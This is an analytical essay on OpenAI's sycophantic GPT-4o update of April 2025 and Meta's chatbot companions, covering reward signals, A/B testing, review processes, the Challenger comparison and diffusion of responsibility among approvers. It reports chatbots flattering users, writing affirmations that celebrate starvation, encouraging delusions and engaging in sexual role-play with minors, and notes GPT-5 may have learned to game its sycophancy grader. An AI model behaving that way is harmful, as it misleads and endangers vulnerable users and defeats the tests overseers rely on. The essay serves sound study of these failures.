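### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day, when Sam Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated going hungry. ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

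By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company tried to reduce the flattery quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had already ruled it out in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. As Fortune pointed out, the company had written in it that "the assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them."

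The version OpenAI restored was also too flattering. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI internally called the April update HH and the late-March version before it GG. Altman wrote after the failure that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI restored GG instead of an earlier version because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. It adjusted GG's system prompt but still accepted some flattery in exchange for better scores.

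### What each step of the review showed

The review began with what OpenAI calls offline evaluations, automated tests of a model's maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. HH's results "generally looked good", including those for behaviour. But none of the tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

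Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic, a competitor, had built one in 2022. A simple version would show the model a weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the two assessments.

OpenAI also asked experienced model designers to talk to each new version at length. It called these sessions "vibe checks" and meant them to catch what the automated tests and A/B tests missed. Some testers said HH "felt" slightly off.

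The safety evaluations were the only step that OpenAI described as able to block a launch. They mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but used the results mainly to track overall progress. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, it added red teaming and checks for extreme dangers such as help with bioweapons. It hasn't said whether HH, an update to a year-old model that it expected to be "fairly subtle", went through either.

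The only step that could stop HH focused on malicious users, so it largely didn't cover HH's main fault, which affected ordinary users, such as someone asking for an opinion on a poem.

In a small A/B test, OpenAI compared several candidate versions of the update on users' ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used ChatGPT. The version called HH did best. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

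The accounts differ on what the testers reported. OpenAI wrote that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off, was too eager to keep a conversation going, and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

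Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was never included in the formal test results, but they describe quite different warnings. A vague feeling about tone is easier to discount than a complaint about excessive praise, which was the fault that users found and that the Model Spec prohibited. Neither account identifies the person who approved the launch, though Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

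### How the flattery got into the model

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Separate signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company decides how much each signal counts.

OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They affected how the model used feedback, its memory of past conversations and how recent its data was. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

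An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. A user presents a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter. The main signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Users' thumbs give the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of w, the total scores are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

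The flattering answer scores higher only when w is greater than one third. Suppose three teams each propose a change that adds 0.15 to w. Each team tests its own change alone, finds that the honest answer still scores higher, at 0.755 to 0.645, and reports no problem. With all three changes, w is 0.45 and the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.735 to 0.665. In reality, only the thumbs signal was a reward of this kind, and OpenAI had weaker evidence about the other changes. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but not in general.

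The developer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in this way for the first time (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison, 2025). But the company had already relied on users' preferences in another form. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the answers people chose in millions of daily side-by-side comparisons. Early versions trained heavily this way did little better at science or reasoning, but people loved them on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

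According to people who worked on the model, some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make it unsafe. The signals had worked so well with users that engineers kept using them in later updates.

### Why an A/B test can favour a harmful version

Suppose a company gives 10,000 users a flattering version of its chatbot and leaves another 10,000 with the old one. In each group, 200 people are prone to delusions, which the flattering version encourages. The company counts how many people come back daily.

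| Users | Old version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 ordinary users | 4,900 (50%) | 5,096 (52%) |
| 200 vulnerable users | 100 (50%) | 160 (80%) |
| All 10,000 | 5,000 (50%) | 5,256 (52.6%) |

The flattering version wins by 256 users, a difference too large to be chance. The chatbot is harming 60 of those users, but the test counts them as successes. Even if all 200 vulnerable users had stopped using the chatbot, the flattering version would still have won by 96.

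OpenAI already had a reason to doubt that daily use showed people were benefiting. In autumn 2024 it had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so the study doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, but it does mean a rise in daily use can be a bad sign.

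The people at greatest risk may also be too few to show up in the results of a small trial. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, there would be seven such people in a trial group of 10,000 and about 560,000 among 800 million users.

A trial can also end before the harm begins. If, for example, the flattering version had a two-point advantage in the first week and lost half a point every week after that, as people stopped trusting its praise, a two-week test would show an average advantage of 1.75 points. The advantage would be gone by the fifth week, and over thirteen weeks the version would be on average a point worse than the old one. OpenAI gave roughly this explanation in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

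OpenAI may still have measured its users' preferences correctly. The complaints came from its most vocal users, who could compare screenshots and see that the model flattered everyone, while a person in the trial saw only pleasant answers to their own questions. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 that August, many people demanded GPT-4o back. Most users may have liked HH, but OpenAI was wrong to treat that as a sufficient reason to release it.

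### How much the testers' unease was worth

OpenAI wrote that it launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and that this was "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers' vibe checks.

Most of the good results that the company weighed against a few testers' unease had no bearing on flattery. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 updates make a model noticeably more flattering, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 of these and, for various reasons, about 180 of the other 900. Their unease then raises the chance that an update is flattering from 10% to 31% (80 of 260). High scores in maths and coding don't lower that chance, because a flattering model can earn them as easily as a blunt one.

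Suppose the A/B test favours 72 of the 80 flattering updates, because people enjoy praise, but only 90 of the 180 others. Of the 162 updates that worry the testers but do well in the A/B test, 72 are flattering, or 44%. Once somebody had raised the possibility of flattery, the good A/B result should have made OpenAI more suspicious.

The numbers are invented, and the answer depends on how often the testers raise false alarms. If they object to nearly every update, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI hasn't said how many earlier updates felt off to somebody and turned out fine.

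OpenAI could have spent a few days trying flattery prompts to find out. Instead it asked whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". That question made the testers responsible for showing that the model was bad. If the company had asked whether anyone had shown that HH's behaviour was acceptable, the main evidence would have been the A/B test, which recorded only what people liked.

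### The burden of proof before the Challenger launch

The best-known case of a reversed burden of proof is the launch of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart just over a minute into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it.

The afternoon before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature would drop overnight to the low twenties Fahrenheit, about −5 °C. In a conference call that evening, they told NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53 °F (12 °C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, argued that cold would harden the rings and make them seal more slowly. He compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

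Boisjoly's testimony appears in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission. He testified that when NASA asked him to put a figure on his concern, he "had no data to quantify it," although he had been trying to get some since October. He did have photographs of thick black soot that had got past the rings on the coldest flight, but someone on the call pointed out that soot had also got past them on a launch at 75 °F.

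A senior NASA engineer said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer but took thirty. Its senior manager in Utah told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund gave way, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready. Lund testified that he and his colleagues had instead tried that evening to prove the boosters would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that no such proof was possible. Five of the joints held even on the flight that ended in disaster, so it was not true that cold made every joint fail.

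Given the same inconclusive evidence, a company that launches unless someone shows a danger will go ahead, while one that requires evidence of safety first will wait. Boisjoly and OpenAI's testers both judged from experience that something was wrong, but they had no numbers to set against the other side's.

The comparison with Challenger has limits. Boisjoly described a specific way the joint could fail, and his company, Thiokol, formally recommended against launching. No one has reported that OpenAI's testers recommended blocking HH. The people who decided at OpenAI also knew that some testers were uneasy, whereas NASA's top launch officials had never heard of Thiokol's objection. The Commission thought those officials would probably have stopped the launch if they had known all the facts.

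The biggest difference is that OpenAI could reverse its decision. It makes sense to demand less proof before a release that can be undone in a day than before a rocket launch. But this argument is weaker for a product with 500 million weekly users, because restoring the old model doesn't undo what users did over the weekend on the new model's advice.

### How a fault becomes normal

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to please a major customer. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years on the records, concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's decision was a mistake and not misconduct. She attributed it to the normalization of deviance, her term for a gradual process in which people come to accept departures from their own standards.

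Hot gas was never supposed to damage the O-rings. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that when it did, engineers analysed the damage and tried to fix the cause, for example with heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept coming back, they judged the damage acceptable and later accepted more of it. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan insisted that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". The engineers' analysis had convinced them it was safe to fly.

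NASA's procedures then made the fault harder to see. The agency placed a formal restriction on launches because of the damage, and the manager of the booster project waived it six times in a row before Challenger. NASA also stopped counting O-ring damage as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports about it went to senior officials. The Commission itself found that neither Thiokol's managers nor NASA's booster managers had thought the damage critical. That supports Vaughan, because managers who saw no danger could ignore the damage without pressure from a customer. The pressure on the night before the launch was also real, and it influenced people who had already accepted years of damage.

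Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, more quickly. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. If each made the model 10% more flattering than the last, the total increase would be 61% (1.1^5), but anyone comparing one version with the next would see only a small change. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and he asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy "for a while". Altman later judged that GG was already too flattering, so staff who used it every day may have found HH only a little worse.

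Vaughan said in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that "behaviour that outsiders see as objectively deviant can become normal" inside an organisation. This could explain why HH shocked the public so much more than it shocked the testers, but not why the testers noticed anything. NASA explained away years of measured damage, whereas OpenAI had not measured flattery at all. Its failure was partly an ordinary gap in testing, which can be explained without a slow change of standards.

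### What OpenAI promised, and what happened next

OpenAI's most important promise was to make behaviour launch-blocking. Invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems would now be able to stop a release. OpenAI committed itself to act on testers' judgment or indirect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It would also:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its other tests and A/B trials
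- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision
- let some volunteers try certain models before launch
- check more thoroughly that models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on the model released that August, reports that the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so GPT-5 may have learned partly to score well with the grader. The company gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell what score would have stopped the launch.

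In the system card, OpenAI put off assessing emotional dependence, saying it was still too hard to measure. In October, OpenAI reported in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reduced poor answers to people in distress by 65–80%. It had also created a test for emotional reliance.

Long conversations remained a weak point, and OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could "degrade" in them. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who tested GPT-5 that autumn, praised its advice but found that it missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) noted that most published tests of sycophancy used a single question and answer. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health.

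OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o is harder to reconcile with the promise. After users complained about GPT-5's colder tone, Altman restored the older model for paying subscribers, even though it had scored nearly three times worse than GPT-5 on OpenAI's own sycophancy test. A fair argument for this is that adults were choosing a product they knew and missed. But the people most attached to a flattering chatbot may also be the ones it harms. OpenAI kept the model until February 2026, when 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, according to Fortune (2026).

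Commercial pressure returned quickly too. In October 2025, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman ordered "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, according to the Journal's investigation. The company said it had adjusted its training to keep such signals from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced them with expert review. That month, executives also overruled employees who wanted to delay another model, GPT-5.2, to improve it. Nothing in the report suggests that the employees were worried about the model's behaviour.

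OpenAI did halt some releases in 2026. But its May 2025 promise was about cases where users like a model and the testers don't, and GPT-5's scores can't show what the company would do in such a case.

Lawsuits against OpenAI may reveal more. Families of users who killed themselves or became delusional accuse the company of putting engagement before safety with GPT-4o. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in April 2025. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, so the problem his parents describe predates HH. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court. Like others, it says it's still unclear how far chatbots cause such illness.

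In October 2026, eight states sued as well, alleging that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable and had then abused that trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people that many other AI products lack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. In June, 42 attorneys general had already ordered OpenAI to hand over records on sycophancy and user retention, as Tech Times reported in *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If those records include the testers' notes on HH, they could show whether the testers had named the fault before the launch.

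## Meta's chatbot companions, 2024 to 2026: many approvals and a decision from the top

Meta's safety staff put their worry about the company's chatbots in writing, and it was much more specific than the vague unease OpenAI's testers had about a flattering chatbot. In early 2024 Meta released AI companions, chatbots with invented personalities that people could talk to for company or romance. Teenagers could use them too.

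In August 2025, Reuters revealed that staff from several Meta departments had approved a rulebook for these chatbots that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. As far as outsiders know, none of them objected to that passage. In January 2026, the public learned through a lawsuit that senior safety and policy staff had objected to Meta's plans for the companions, but somebody more senior had overruled them and the launch went ahead.

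### The rulebook

Meta's rulebook, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, was more than 200 pages long. Employees and contractors used it to judge which answers were acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Reuters obtained a copy, and Global News republished its story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the story, the document listed approvals from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist.

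The rules on children had limits. A bot could comment on a child's attractiveness, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes another rule, which barred bots from describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. Rules on other subjects let a bot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A bot could also write a false article saying that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, if it added that the claim was untrue.

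Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited content that sexualises children. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. In Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, Meta offered a slightly different defence, that the passages were hypothetical examples and not actual policy.

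Somebody wrote this rule deliberately, since the rulebook also set out where the romantic talk should stop. Still, any 200-page document contains mistakes, and perhaps nobody senior at Meta wanted the rule. The second defence is weaker, because a contractor grading a chatbot's answer follows the nearest example in the rulebook as if it were policy.

In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, Senator Edward Markey (2025) asked how such an example could get into the document and who had to approve it. He also asked whether Meta's red teamers used the document. If they judged the bots by it, a bot that flirted with a child would have passed the test.

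The developer Simon Willison called the leaked rules "grim", but he also thought documents like this were some of the best descriptions of how chatbots can be expected to behave, and he wanted AI companies to be more open about them. Publishing the rules would have been an easy way to get them reviewed, because outsiders needed no training to see what was wrong with the passage on children.

### How examples change the question

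A company can't tell thousands of raters to use their common sense, because they would disagree about what is acceptable. So Meta's rulebook gave sample requests, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable response. For "kids fighting", it allowed a picture of a boy punching a girl in the face but not a realistic picture of one small girl impaling another. For "hurting an old man", it allowed punches and kicks but not death or gore.

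Pairs like these show where the line is. Somebody should first have asked whether the product should do this at all, but by the time a pair reaches an approver, its writer has already assumed that it should. Suppose a company's rules allow a homework helper to explain how to bet on a horse but not to suggest how much to bet. An approver could easily spend ten minutes deciding whether to move the line a little, perhaps to rule out quoting the odds, without asking why a homework helper is discussing bets. The forbidden example also makes the permitted one look mild.

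Objecting to the whole pair is harder than moving the line between the two, because the approver has to tell a colleague that the entry shouldn't exist. But that was the right objection to the entry on romance with children. Markey pointed out that the rulebook repeatedly gave examples of conversations with children, even though Meta supposedly bars them from its platforms.

"Where is the line?" is the right question for many subjects. A bot that refused anything about romance could not discuss *Romeo and Juliet* with a 14-year-old, and the entry on children may have begun with a harmless case like this. The format also didn't force the writers to permit something in every entry. They wanted the bots to reject two requests for sexualised pictures of the singer Taylor Swift outright, and suggested answering a third with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

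Meta's long experience with social media may have encouraged the habit. Moderators have to ask where the line between acceptable and unacceptable posts is, because users will post material on both sides of it. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how platforms regulate speech, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling material differs from a company producing it itself. All this is an inference from the finished text, and the drafts and comments could show that the approvers did discuss the first question.

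### Why nobody may have stopped it

The format doesn't explain why people in at least three departments approved the entry. One possible reason is diffusion of responsibility, which John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968).

In an experiment, students at New York University each sat alone in a small room and talked about college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One was of a young man who mentioned that he sometimes had seizures, and later seemed to have one and asked for help. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other people could hear him too.

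Eighty-five percent of the students who thought they were the only listener went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four others. The students couldn't see or hear how anybody else reacted, so they weren't copying other people's calm. When the experimenter came in, many of those who had done nothing were trembling and asked whether the man was all right, so they weren't indifferent.

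If five real people had been listening, and each had independently had a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one of them helped would have been 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. The victim would have been almost exactly as likely to get help as with a single listener, even though each person was less likely to give it.

The largest group had only 13 students, so these percentages are rough, but the general effect is well supported. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest amount. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, where it is obvious that somebody has to act, and when the bystanders were not strangers. Approving a document is not an obvious emergency, but approvers at a company often know each other, so we can't tell from the experiments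 how strong the effect was at Meta.

Approvers can often see who has already signed, which may make things worse. In another experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two other people in the room had been told to ignore it. A fifth approver gets the same kind of reassurance from seeing four signatures already on the page.

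### What five approvals are worth

Suppose a document needs five approvals, and each approver who reads it properly has a 60% chance of catching a given fault. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4^5, or about 1%. If each approver instead skims because four others are reading it too, and has only a 15% chance of catching the fault, the chance that all five miss it rises to 0.85^5, or about 44%.

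| Approvers | Each one catches | Faults that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One, reading properly | 60% | 40% |
| Five, reading properly | 60% | 1% |
| Five, relying on each other | 15% | 44% |
| Five, with a shared blind spot | 60% on average | 20% |

Five reviewers who rely on each other do slightly worse than one who doesn't. They would do better than the one if each caught more than about 17% of problems. The company sees five signatures whether or not the reviewers rely on each other, and may believe that the chance of all five missing a problem is 1%, as it would be if they worked independently.

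The last row of the table covers faults that nobody at the company recognizes as faults. Suppose these make up one fault in five, and each approver catches 75% of the rest. Each approver still catches 60% of all faults on average. But the five together let through about 20%, nearly all of them of this unrecognized kind, and a hundred more approvers from the same company wouldn't change that.

Nobody outside Meta knows which row describes the rulebook. The number of approvers isn't public either. If the approvers skimmed the rulebook, Meta could fix the problem by giving each of them fewer pages and a clear question. If they read the entry and thought it acceptable, Meta needs approvers who think differently, such as a paediatrician or a parents' group.

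### Evidence from real checks

No AI company has published figures on how often its approvers catch faults, alone or together. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often has to check a drug before the first one gives it. In 2020, Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research on these double checks and found too little good evidence to say whether they reduce errors. A year later, Westbrook and colleagues reported on watching nurses give more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. In nearly all the compulsory double checks, the first nurse shared information that led the second towards the expected answer, so the checks were hardly independent. The researchers found no clear sign that these checks prevented errors.

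An executive who approves a launch from the product team's summary is in much the same position as the second nurse who checks a dose. Unlike the nurse, though, people who approve a rulebook have no right answer to compare it with.

Researchers have tried several ways of organising checks, using teams of AI agents in place of people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching the 27 needed to reach 95% costs at least $1,445 a patient on average.

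Either a single agent did the whole job or a team of nine did, with a manager dividing the work among eight programmers, all running on the same AI model. With the strongest model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 or less with the two weakest.

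Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix a danger to patients when they found one. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it removed 84% of the average gap.

Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, whether the manager, the other programmers or special reviewers did it, and even when their instructions stressed safety. Telling each programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't reliably close the gap either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change anybody's work, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over an ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification at the start, the gain was about 32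 points, and this combination was the most reliable.

The result may not carry over to people. All the models came from Anthropic, and AI models may keep to their assigned tasks more strictly than employees do. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's teams were only 3 points worse than a single agent, and diffusion of responsibility explained the other models' gaps less clearly. Still, the agents did little better when everybody was responsible. At Meta, the equivalent of a safety lead would be one person responsible for everything the 200-page rulebook let a bot say to a child, with the power to delete entries. The chief ethicist may have had that job or may have been just one more approver.

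### Replacing the approvers with a machine

In 2025 Meta began replacing people with AI in most of its reviews, a plan Allyn and Bond revealed in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). The change came too late to explain either decision about the chatbots. Meta was rolling out the new system in April and May 2025, more than a year after it had launched the companions, and human staff had approved the rulebook.

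The plan could affect what happens to the next such rulebook. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, argued that AI could not overcome Meta's flawed policies. This seems right for any automated reviewer that checks products against written rules. If the rules permit romantic conversations with children, the reviewer will approve every bot that has them, while a human reviewer might object to at least one. It isn't known whether Meta's system uses the chatbot rulebook.

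A former Meta executive told NPR that the change would create higher risks if it meant faster launches with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition". Opposition matters because part of a reviewer's job is to argue with the product team, and a questionnaire that lists a risk doesn't replace that argument. Another former employee said the change "almost seems self-defeating", because outsiders examine every Meta launch closely and regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously.

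On the other hand, a program checks page 140 as carefully as page 1, and it doesn't skip anything because legal may have already checked it. Meta said it audits the automated decisions but gave no figures, and an audit has to be large to find rare mistakes. Suppose a system makes 18,000 decisions a year and gets 18 of them badly wrong. If people audit a random 2% of the decisions, they have about a 70% chance (0.98^18) of missing all 18.

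People may also check less carefully when a machine has already checked. In *Lean Back or Lean In?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) had 42 people look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half believed that a robot had already inspected the boards. Towards the end, the robot had missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3. This was one small laboratory study, but it suggests that responsibility can diffuse to a machine as well as to colleagues.

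The leaked documents suggest that users in the European Union could be partly protected from the change, because Meta's headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions about their data and products. In the United States, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, has required Meta since 2012 to review products for privacy. That requirement covers how Meta handles teenagers' data but not whether a chatbot should flirt with them.

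### The decision to launch the companions

More careful approvers might have caught the passage in the rulebook, but they would have made less difference to the companions, because Meta's safety staff had already warned of the danger.

The evidence comes from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained internal emails and messages, and a court filing made some of them public on 26 January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes three objections by named people:

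- In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, opposed a product that would let adults create romantic AI characters under the age of 18. Sinha did not think it "advisable or defensible".
- Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that the safety staff should push to block this, because "it sexualizes minors".
- Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked, and he predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

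Reuters gives no date for Clegg's email, so it may have come after the launch.

Sinha and Davis seem to have won their argument, at least on paper. In a February 2024 message, an employee whose name is redacted in the filing relayed Zuckerberg's view that adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance, and that "explicit" conversations should be blocked for at least the younger teenagers. Stone relied on this message in Meta's defence. He said that even the state's selection of documents "clearly" showed Zuckerberg giving these directions, and accused the attorney general of cherry-picking.

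The safety staff lost the wider argument over how cautious to be. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship", and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. In March, two employees wrote to each other that he had rejected parental controls and that staff were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. One said that they had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the AI off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision".

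The filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg himself, which leaves some doubt about what he wanted. The evidence about parental controls, for example, is an employee's account of what the AI group's leaders said Zuckerberg had decided. Managers who want to end an argument may invoke the chief executive and exaggerate what he said. The meeting summary is better evidence, since somebody presumably wrote it as a record, but it is still a paraphrase. The state also chose which messages to file. Even so, different people writing over several weeks described Zuckerberg as wanting fewer restrictions than his safety staff did. In its reply to Reuters, Meta didn't deny this but defended the two limits he had set.

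One argument for what he reportedly wanted is that adults read and write erotic fiction, and many of them would resent a chatbot that refused to discuss sex. That argument is much harder to make for teenagers. Parental controls fit a principle of choice rather well, because they would have restricted only the families that chose to use them.

Even the limits that Zuckerberg did set seem to have failed. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included sexualised underage characters and would take part in sexual role-play with users of any age. According to New York University's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, Damon McCoy, a professor there and an expert witness for the state in the lawsuit, later cited internal Meta tests in which the chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. That was the worst result, and without the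 test dates we can't tell whether anyone saw it before the launch. An executive's instructions can't control a chatbot unless somebody tests whether the chatbot follows them.

The limits also resemble the rulebook's. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers, but romance chatbots for under-18s went ahead. The rulebook allowed romantic talk with a child but not descriptions of sexual actions. Both draw the line between romance and explicit sex, though it would have been safer to rule out romance too. No published document connects the two, and the people who wrote the rulebook may have drawn the same line independently. But if they were carrying out a decision from above, it would be hard to call the passage on romantic talk an error, and the people who approved the rulebook would have had a better reason to let it through than diffusion of responsibility,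 because they would have thought the matter was settled.

The published evidence suggests that people at Meta raised concerns about the companions and were overruled. The safety lead in the experiment with AI agents could change anybody's work. Davis had a similar title, but the leaders of Meta's AI group could reject her colleagues' proposals by citing the chief executive.

### What the courts decided, and what Meta changed

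New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which produced two large judgments in 2026, began over the design of Facebook and Instagram and the dangers that children met there. The state sued in December 2023, before the companions existed, so the judgments should not be read simply as verdicts on the chatbots. Chatbots came into the case late, and Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that Torrez won access to Meta's chatbot records only at a hearing in November 2025. Meta had called the request "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial.

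On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer-protection law. According to Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026), the jurors considered whether Meta had misled users about safety and hidden what it knew about sexual exploitation and children's mental health. They counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. The state's summary of its claims, the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), does not mention chatbots, so the verdict doesn't establish whether launching the companions was unlawful.

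Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the second phase without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards repairing the harm. Chatbots did come up in this phase. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, the judge observed that Meta had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety tools, and had then "expressed exasperated surprise" that people weren't using its chatbots as intended. Since Meta knew that teenagers get around its safety tools, it should have expected people to use its chatbots in unintended ways.

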